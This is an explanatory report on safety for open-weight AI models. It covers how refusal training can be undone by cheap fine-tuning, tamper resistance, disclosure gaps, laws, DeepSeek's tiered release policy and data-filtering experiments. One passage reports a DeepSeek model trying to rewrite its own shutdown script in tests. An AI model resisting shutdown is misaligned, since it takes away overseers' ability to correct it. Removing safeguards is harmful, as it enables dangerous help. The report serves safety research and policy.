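# Safety practice and technical safeguards for open-weight AI models

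## What changes when a model's weights are published?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on machines its developer controls, and users reach it through a chat application or a programming interface (API).

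Developers of both open-weight and closed models try to keep them from helping with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or building biological weapons. Many of their methods only work while the developer runs the model and can see how people use it. Once the weights are published, anyone who has them can run the model in private, retrain it and pass the result on. The safety of an open-weight model therefore rests largely on what the developer did before release and on how hard that work is to undo.

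### Weights and training

A language model converts text into numbers, combines these with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights determine how likely each continuation is, so changing them changes the model's answers. Large models have billions of weights. Nobody writes them by hand, and no line in the weights file holds a particular fact or rule of conduct.

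Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model starts with random weights and predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens long. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining.

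A model that has only been pretrained continues text well but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on much less data to teach it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Developers do it during post-training, and anyone else who has the weights can do it later, for instance to adapt the model to legal drafting or a minority language.

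Fine-tuning can add refusals to a model or remove them, and removing them takes far fewer resources than developing the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, states that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove the refusals added in post-training.

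Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software normally comes with a permissive licence and everything needed to rebuild it. Meta publishes Llama's weights and the code to run them, but not the training code, and its licence has conditions. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, comes with its data and code as well, but still has limits on use. There are several levels of access between fully closed and fully open models, including APIs that let customers fine-tune a model without getting its weights. The difference between open weights and open source matters a good deal to researchers who want to reproduce a model or trace the source of a flaw. It matters less for misuse, because anyone with the weights and ordinary software can run and alter a model, and a licence that forbids harmful use does not physically stop anyone.

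### Three places for a safeguard

Someone who asks a chatbot for help making a nerve agent may not get it because the model lacks the information, because the model refuses, or because the system around the model blocks the request or the response.

A safeguard in the model's knowledge leaves the model without a useful answer. The developer may have kept the relevant material out of the pretraining data (data filtering) or tried to remove the knowledge afterwards (unlearning). Refusal training is a safeguard in the model's behaviour. It trains the model to decline questions that it still has the knowledge to answer. The system around the model includes everything that is not in the weights. A guard model, which is a separate classifier, can screen both questions and answers. The company can also check who its customers are, monitor usage for patterns of abuse, and ban accounts.

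Leading closed developers rely on a combination of these, and publication affects each of them differently. The system safeguards stop being enforceable because, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access to the model. A developer can still publish a guard model alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable. A company that builds a customer-service bot on an open model has good reason to use the guard model, but someone who wants dangerous help can run the weights on their own hardware without it.

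Refusal training is still present in a model's published weights. It works for everyone who uses the model unmodified, which is probably most people, but it exists only as values of the weights, which users can now change. AISI describes it as often easy to reverse.

Data filtering holds up better because the model never learned the filtered material. An attacker has to supply that material and teach it to the model, rather than just switch existing knowledge back on. Tse and colleagues count filtering among the most durable defences now available. They say its main gap is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given while running, for example through a search tool.

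These cases differ in tamper resistance, which is the amount of data, computation and skill it takes to undo a safeguard by tampering with the model. Tampering means changing a model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while it runs) in a way that weakens its safeguards. This can happen by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data sometimes weakens a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that the realistic aim is to make doing so onerous.

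### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its flagship model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version, which it could do because it ran the model itself. A few months later the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people went on to download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Casper and colleagues compare the two cases. If gpt-oss had turned out to have a comparable fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked users to switch, but it could not have changed or removed the copies already on other people's machines.

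Bengio and colleagues regard removing a model from hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, who will not look for a copy elsewhere. A determined person will keep looking, and needs only one surviving copy. Patches are similarly limited because they protect only the people who install them. A business that built its product on the flawed version has the same flaw in its product and may never hear of the fix, and someone who values the flaw has no reason to update.

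The developer also has no record of how people use downloaded copies. A closed provider that sees a new way of bypassing its refusals can trace the accounts involved and adjust its filters, but the developer of an open model may not learn that the bypass exists.

Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. The developer therefore has to rely heavily on testing done before release. The published weights stay the same, while attackers can keep trying methods that nobody had thought of at the time, on hardware that gets cheaper. Time also reduces some of the risk, because defenders can prepare and attackers, like other users, become less interested in the old model as better ones appear.

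### Who can change a model, and for whom

How much tamper resistance is enough depends on who is trying. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone. They run the model with ready-made software and, if it refuses, try published jailbreaks (prompts that get round a refusal) or other off-the-shelf tools.
- Skilled developers have a single server and know how to use public tools for fine-tuning and editing models.
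- Professional teams can retrain the full model and build larger systems around it, such as agents that carry out long tasks.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power on the scale of a model developer.

Most people are ordinary users, and many lack either the skill or the wish to remove a safeguard themselves. But a capable team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result as a derivative (a modified copy of a released model), which ordinary users can then download and run like any other model. A safeguard that stops 99 people in 100 may therefore protect very little if the hundredth is willing to share the modified model.

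Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The largest open models take substantial computing power and technical expertise to run, and more to fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from those models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. This is a real limit today but not a very firm one, because people can rent computing power by the hour and smaller models keep getting better.

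### What openness is good for

Most of the benefits of publishing weights also come from the developer's loss of control. Outsiders with the weights can check a developer's claims about its model and attack the model with the tools real adversaries would use. Some safety research requires the weights, including much of the work on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work needs this access.

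A hospital or law firm can run an open model on its own machines, so confidential records stay on site. Researchers and businesses that cannot afford to train a large model can adapt one to a language or trade that the big developers neglect. Because release is irreversible, the supplier cannot withdraw or alter the copies its customers already hold. Open weights also spread the ability to build, study and govern AI beyond a handful of companies and countries. Bengio and colleagues accept that, for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate.

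### How far open models trail closed ones

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Publishing a model weaker than several others on Hugging Face adds little risk. Publishing the strongest open model in the world may add a good deal, even if closed models outperform it, because closed models come with filters, monitoring and bans. People disagree about how much weight marginal risk should carry in a decision to publish, but estimating it requires some idea of the capability gap between open and closed models.

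On general ability, that distance was about three months at the start of December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were published on November 4, and the lag grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI used its own index to estimate an average lag of four months over the previous year.

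The estimated lag is longer for hacking ability. AISI put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and judged in December that the gap had broadly held (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the open model that then led its cyber index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cyber, and found it about eight months behind the leading American models.

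These numbers do not really conflict, since they concern different models, tests and dates. A range of three to eight months covers all of them. The cyber figures are probably more useful for questions of safety, because an average over many skills can hide a strength or weakness in the one that matters. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, so they are no guide to biology, for example. All the estimates compare publicly available models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open models are further behind the strongest existing systems than the figures suggest.

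AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. It estimates that network defenders have four to seven months to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their networks before anyone can download a similar model without the safeguards.

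## Is there an industry standard for safe open-weight development?

There is no single industry standard for publishing model weights safely. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common rule among developers or governments for when a company should release an advanced model openly. One company could publish a model with minimal evaluation even if another considered that model too dangerous to release.

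"Standard" can mean a legal requirement, a practice that most developers share, or a recommendation from an expert body. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require the largest developers to assess severe risks or report on them, but few of the rules are specific to open weights. Developers' practices differ widely, and several leading open-weight companies publish almost nothing about their safety tests. The most detailed expert guidance, from November 2026, is voluntary.

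### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets fewer requirements for some open models than for closed ones. As adopted in 2024, it exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer has to release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and publish the weights and basic information about the model. An open-weight model with a restrictive licence may not qualify. Developers who qualify still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

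The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to Tse and colleagues, the main duties for developers of such models, including open ones, are to evaluate the model, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections.

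The European Commission (2025) describes the safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice as a set of state-of-the-art practices that developers of systemic-risk models can rely on to comply with the Act. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the Code agree to test models with methods that match the abilities of the people who might misuse them, such as fine-tuning. They also agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they cannot find any after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get the versions of the model with the fewest safety measures.

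These measures apply to both open and closed models, but they should lead to harder tests for open ones. Someone who misuses a downloaded model can fine-tune it, so a test that matches their abilities has to include fine-tuning. On this reading, the Code comes close to calling for worst-case testing, which measures what a model can do after a capable adversary has modified it. Özcan and colleagues add that the Code notes that open models are hard to monitor after release. It therefore encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

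Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model becomes a "provider", with legal duties of their own, once the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a change as significant if it used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who does this to a large model and publishes the result will normally fall below the threshold, although the modified model may be more dangerous than the original. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

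In the United States, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal framework for open-weight models in mid-2025. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have since passed laws on the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three laws require a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, from 2028 at the earliest, to check that they comply with the law's requirements for their safety frameworks.

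California law defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing weights. The law's disclosure rule applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and have annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up below the revenue limit can therefore publish a very capable open model without being subject to the rule. The rule makes it harder for covered companies to release weights without telling the public whether anyone tested them, but it lets developers choose the tests and does not specify what result should stop a release.

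Özcan and colleagues note that China's binding 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Developers must register algorithms, assess security before deployment and label AI-generated content, or face large fines or suspension. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no binding national regulation or standard that explicitly addressed frontier risks, such as models helping people develop biological weapons.

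China's official guidance goes further than its law. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14, 2026. Tse and colleagues report that the committee wants developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a downloaded model.

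Voluntary documents can matter a good deal in China, however. The Future of Life Institute says that regulators consult TC260's recommended technical standards when they judge whether a company has met its binding duties. One of these standards, on the security of generative AI services, has in practice become the benchmark for the legally required security assessment. The governance framework is looser, but the Institute saw its previous version as a sign that the government intended to set national standards for frontier risks.

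It is unclear whether those standards will restrict open weights. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source and to "ensure security and controllability". Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

### What developers do

The index is the broadest recent comparison of companies' safety practices, although it was not designed for open weights. Its researchers collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts graded the nine companies on a scale with a maximum of 4.3. The three that had published the weights of their flagship models scored low, with 0.88 for Z.ai, 0.47 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for France's Mistral. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66, and OpenAI scored 2.28.

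The scores also cover matters such as whistleblowing and military contracts, so they are a poor measure of how safely a company publishes weights. The evidence on individual models is more useful. In the table below, "not disclosed" means the Future of Life Institute found no public mention of a practice, and "not done" means the company said it had not done it. The index judged the closed flagships of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba, so their rows are included for comparison and do not describe these companies' open-weight models (gpt-oss, Gemma, Llama and the open Qwen models).

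| Developer and model | Weights | Dangerous-capability tests | Tests with safeguards reduced | Outside testers before release | Virology score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Public | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 100 |
| Z.ai GLM-5 | Public | Details not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not done | 98.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Public | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 100 |
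| Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max | Closed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 99.5 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | Published | Yes, by outside testers | Yes | 99.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Closed | Published | Yes | Yes | 84.0 |
| Meta Muse Spark | Closed | Published | Yes | Yes | No score |

None of the three open flagships came with published results from tests for dangerous capabilities. Z.ai said it released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations, but it gave no details of those evaluations. It also published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software. The Future of Life Institute did not count this as a risk assessment, because Z.ai presented it as a measure of the model's ability.

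This is the opposite of what one would expect from the risks, since the developer of an open model depends most on testing before release. But publishing weights is probably not the main reason for the gap. Alibaba's closed flagship is missing the same disclosures as DeepSeek's and Mistral's open ones, and the companies that disclose the most are all American. None of the nine companies disclosed an independent review of its safety evaluations, or a controlled trial of whether its current flagship helps people cause harm.

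The virology scores come from a benchmark run by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The benchmark consists of hazardous, expert-level questions about viruses that models ought to refuse. The Center averages the score with five other measures on which lower is better, so a score of 100 evidently means that the model refused none of the questions. The Center tested GLM-5.1 for Z.ai and a preview of Qwen3.6 Max for Alibaba, both slightly newer than the models in the table.

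On this evidence, the open flagships rarely refuse such questions even before anyone tampers with them. Refusal training is common, and China's binding rules require models to refuse certain requests, but a model can refuse many kinds of request and still answer these questions. Gemini's score of 99.5 shows that closed models can have the same weakness. However, Google can filter dangerous requests to Gemini, while anyone who downloads DeepSeek V4 can run it without filters.

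The gap between open and closed models is smaller across all six of the Center's measures, which also cover lying under pressure and resistance to malicious instructions. Lower scores are better. GPT-5.5 averaged 42.3, GLM-5.1 averaged 54.5, slightly better than Gemini's 57.7, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 60.2. Mistral Large 3 had the worst result at 69.3. A developer's overall safety score may therefore not show how its model behaves on the few questions that could contribute to a catastrophe.

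The index also has an indicator for whether companies prevent users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for all seven companies in its review that had released weights: OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Their models included gpt-oss, Gemma and Llama 4. In summer 2026, it repeated the finding for five of these companies and added Mistral. It noted newer open models from OpenAI and Google but did not say whether they had such safeguards.

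Leaving out this safeguard is the closest thing to a shared practice in the evidence, but it does not show that these developers took no precautions. Filtering the training data, for example, makes a model harder to adapt to dangerous uses, although it doesn't protect the model's refusals. None of the index's 37 indicators is devoted to data filtering, so a company gets no separate credit for it.

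Worst-case testing and staged release are so far practices of individual companies. OpenAI published a worst-case study of gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines, an American start-up, published one of its Inkling model. OpenAI and Meta also tested versions of their closed flagships with fewer refusals, but this covers only part of the worst case, because an adversary with the weights can also train the model to be better at the harmful task. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, giving vetted security partners access before it published the weights. The index does not cover Thinking Machines, NVIDIA or Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, so it provides no evidence about their practices.

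### How much developers disclose

Published safety results were also rare in a larger review of Chinese models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises research by the firm SemiAnalysis, which Reuters had reported. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found a safety result it could match to that specific model for 31 of them, and no safety disclosure for 813.

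The percentage depends partly on what the firm counted. The count starts in 2021, before most of today's concerns about dangerous capabilities arose, and gives an obscure early model the same weight as a current flagship. The percentage might be higher or lower if the firm counted only the strongest recent models. China Economic Review also gives no matching figure for American or European companies, so the percentage is not enough to determine how far Chinese practice differs from practice elsewhere.

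The timing of disclosures matters more for open-weight models. Only nine of the 857 models (1.1%) had a published result at or before launch. Outsiders can run their own tests once an open model is released, which partly makes up for a developer's silence, but by then it is too late to use the results to argue against the release.

Companies may also test models and keep the results private. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks. DeepSeek did not publish the evaluation's scope or date. Experts told the newspaper that Beijing's wariness about AI risks encourages Chinese companies to be discreet, while American companies publish risk reports partly to raise money. If they are right, a blank entry for DeepSeek may reflect local incentives as much as a lack of testing.

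The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this limit, and writes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose. Companies can settle the question by answering its survey. Z.ai answered and said it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release, so the table has "not done" for Z.ai. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not reply. Z.ai's entry looks worse because the company disclosed more, so it would be a mistake to rank it below the others on this point.

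Developers also disclose some information through channels that the table leaves out. Tse and colleagues cite the peer review of DeepSeek's R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, as an example of good documentation. Peer review lets outside experts question a developer's methods, but this paper was published about eight months after the weights, too late for the review to affect the release.

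Publishing a policy does not guarantee disclosure about particular models either. Meta had a safety framework when it released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025, but Özcan and colleagues found that it published no assessment of the models against that framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. Mistral had reportedly committed to the EU's Code of Practice by July 2025, but a year later the index recorded no public mention of dangerous-capability tests or outside testers for Mistral Large 3. This may not breach the Code, because its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

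### What expert bodies recommend

In July 2024, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, published strategies for reducing the risks of open foundation models. Tse and colleagues draw on it for the idea that responsibility is shared along a chain. The original developer trains the model, others adapt it, websites host the copies, and application developers build products on it. Each can do something the others cannot. For example, a hosting site can remove a dangerous derivative, but only the original developer could have changed the training data.

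Tse and colleagues' own framework, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, is much more detailed. It covers only open models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match the best available. It adapts an earlier framework for advanced AI in general, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many of the earlier framework's procedures assume that a developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model. The new framework identifies where those assumptions fail for open weights and replaces them across six stages.

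In *risk identification*, the developer looks for ways that publication could lead to harm, through deliberate misuse or through accidents such as a flaw that spreads from one base model to many products. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, meaning an AI system that escapes human direction, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

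*Risk thresholds* mark the level of risk that is unacceptable. The developer considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and what it could do after skilled modification. The model crosses a threshold when the combined risk from these factors exceeds what society can absorb. For example, the same biological ability is more dangerous where DNA manufacturers do not screen orders. Open weights are available in both well-prepared and badly prepared countries, so a developer would presumably have to plan for the weaker defences.

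Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should be counted as crossing a threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. Filters and monitoring reduce some of the risk from a closed model, and an open model's ability can rise after release when people modify it.

*Risk analysis* is the testing stage. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests a necessary step for open-weight release and want auditors to have full access to the weights. The developer also compares the model with existing tools to estimate its marginal risk. If the training data, the model's tools or the form of release changes significantly, the developer should retest the affected parts. The amount of testing depends on the model's capability, ranging from a simplified evaluation for models far behind the best closed models to the most intensive testing and an outside audit for models that exceed them.

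*Risk evaluation* turns the test results into a decision about release. The framework has three zones:

- Green: the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model itself and for likely modified versions, including ones without refusals. The developer can publish the weights with basic safety practices and documentation.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and by hosting platforms. The developer restricts or stages access, for example by admitting vetted researchers, or by offering the model through an API while it considers whether to publish the weights.
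- Red: the model crosses a red line, an outcome that the framework treats as unacceptable. The developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again.

The yellow zone differs most from the rules for closed models, because identity checks and request filters stop working once the weights are public. A staged release gives the developer and defenders time to find problems, but the developer must still decide at the end whether the weights are safe to release to everyone. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the only options left are wider measures, such as action by hosting sites and better defences.

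*Risk mitigation* calls for developers to do most of their work before release, starting with the choice of training data. Tse and colleagues still recommend publishing guard models, because they help prevent accidents and give other developers a starting point. They assign identity checks and monitoring to hosting platforms and the companies that run the model.

*Risk governance* covers who is responsible for these measures. The developer keeps its internal audits and review boards, and the companies that adapt, host or deploy the model set up their own. Tse and colleagues want model documentation to disclose whether the model uses extended internal reasoning, how the developer monitored that reasoning for safety, and what risk remains. They also warn that hosting sites do not reliably carry a model's use restrictions over to re-uploaded derivatives.

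The framework clearly describes what a careful developer would consider, but auditing a company against it would be hard. It has no numerical thresholds for open-weight models, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet set out thresholds specific to these models. They recommend a holistic judgement instead and expect different actors to reach different conclusions about the same model, so one developer could publish a model that another would hold back, even if both followed the framework in good faith.

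### DeepSeek's release policy

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had no published safety framework. On December 3, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its new policy for managing severe risks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that others have described it as China's first such policy designed for open weights. The policy applies to future releases, so it does not show how DeepSeek tested V4 or earlier models.

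DeepSeek will now decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. For each model, it will assess cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the risk that Tse and colleagues left out. In each field, it will compare the model with the strongest open model and with leading closed models, and put it in one of three tiers:

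- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek can publish their weights under its standard procedures.
- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open model but do not reach the leading closed ones. DeepSeek has to analyse them against red lines, reduce the risks, test them without guardrails and consider a phased release. Its ethics committee, which has at least seven members, must approve publication.
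- L3 models reach or exceed the leading closed models in at least one field. DeepSeek can publish their weights only if the analysis documents a safety margin below critical thresholds, and the committee must approve these releases too.

Sorting by field can show that a model with an average overall score leads in one dangerous skill. The policy also separates the staff who evaluate safety from those who manage releases. It requires future model cards to state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish. If DeepSeek follows this requirement, its next model should have fewer "not disclosed" entries in the table.

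Testing without guardrails means turning off the filters that run on DeepSeek's servers and do not come with the downloaded weights. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's filters and in 12% with them. Testing without guardrails, as ChinaTechNews describes it, is still weaker than the worst-case testing that Tse and colleagues call necessary, because it shows what an ordinary user could get from the downloaded model but not what a skilled team could get by fine-tuning it.

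Another problem with the lowest tier, L1, is that it depends on what other companies have already published. If one developer releases a dangerous open model, DeepSeek can treat a slightly weaker model as L1 and publish it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. The added risk from that one release may well be small. But each stronger release allows stronger models to qualify as L1, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk over successive releases can add up to a substantial one. They recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as the latest model.

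ChinaTechNews also notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for the most capable models. Outsiders will be able to see that DeepSeek approved a release and read its stated reasons, but they won't be able to check how close the model came to a red line.

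## What does filtering the training data achieve, and what does it cost to undo?

Keeping hazardous material out of the pretraining data is among the most durable safeguards for open-weight models, but it is still cheap to undo. For models with up to about seven billion weights, available estimates of the computing cost are about $100 or less, provided the attacker already has the missing material and knows how to train a model on it.

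### How a filter works

The developer first decides what knowledge to keep out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, targets the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as dual-use virology and bioterrorism. The test's answers are not dangerous in themselves, so the researchers could publish most of their methods. Deciding what to remove is harder for a developer who filters for real hazards, because the same virology paper may help both a vaccine maker and an attacker.

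The next step is a keyword screen. The study's training data contained more than 400 million documents, far too many to check with a large language model. EleutherAI's blog summary, *Deep Ignorance*, describes a blocklist of about 6,000 terms that rarely appear outside the target subjects. An ordinary processor can search for these terms very quickly. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set.

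A classifier is then applied to the remaining documents, because a word list is not enough to distinguish a laboratory study that mentions several pathogens from a news story about a hospital that mentions the same ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small language model on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text belonged to the target subjects. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

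The developer also has to choose a threshold, the estimated probability of being hazardous above which the filter removes a document. The filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Suppose a million documents include 10,000 hazardous ones, and a filter removes 50,000 documents, 9,000 of them hazardous. Its recall is 90% (9,000 out of 10,000), and its precision is 18% (9,000 out of 50,000). A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

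A filter with low recall leaves the model with some of the knowledge it was supposed to lack, while low precision removes useful knowledge, such as ordinary medicine. EleutherAI came to see removing too little as the more common danger, because its blocklist could remove almost a tenth of the data with little effect on most general tests. Recall is also hard to check in advance. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may only discover a bad filter at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. They add that web text is in many languages, which makes hazardous material harder to find.

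### What Deep Ignorance found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, using unfiltered data for one and filtered versions for the others. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, with a higher share of instructional and specialised text in the last 50 billion. Since the models otherwise had the same design and training, differences between them can be attributed to the filter.

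The "strong" filter removed every document that the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, removing only 4.96% of the documents there. Both filters were therefore more likely to remove too much than too little.

A model can score above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second test of 1,076 questions that scores each possible answer separately, so the model cannot compare them.

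The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. On the multiple-choice questions, they did better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model. The study reports no loss of unrelated abilities, although EleutherAI's blog post mentions a slight drop with the strong filter on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without an extra round of adversarial training. Circuit breaking is an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's processing of the target subjects. Before any tampering, both versions kept the knowledge out of the model's answers about as well as filtering did.

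The difference appeared once the researchers fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related text, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models with circuit breaking soon returned to the level of the unfiltered model. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably below that level at the end. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering had a more than tenfold advantage over the post-training methods. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text was enough to disable circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

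An attack on the models' internal activations was a partial exception. It raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their scores on the second test. The researchers suspect that it made the models better at guessing, because recovering the facts should have raised both scores.

Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract but came close to the unfiltered model when given it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

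O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model's help, so the model may add little. This is a fair point about simple facts, but it is less reassuring about a beginner who can't follow the paper, because language models are good at explaining difficult text.

The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the biology papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This made little difference to how well the models resisted tampering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

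These models were weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

Evidence from a released model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is less encouraging. OpenAI reduced the biology-related data in its pretraining but not in that of o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. In OpenAI's worst-case study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would suggest, and the company concluded that filtering had produced no easy gains. Reducing the data is a milder step than removing it, and Casper and colleagues take the contrast with Deep Ignorance as a sign that success depends on the details of the filter. Developers rarely publish those details, so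 it is hard to tell which ones mattered.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If a harmless article contains two hazardous sentences, a filter that accepts or rejects whole documents must either discard the article or keep the sentences, which may be enough for a model to learn from. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, but it still learned some French from phrases quoted in them.

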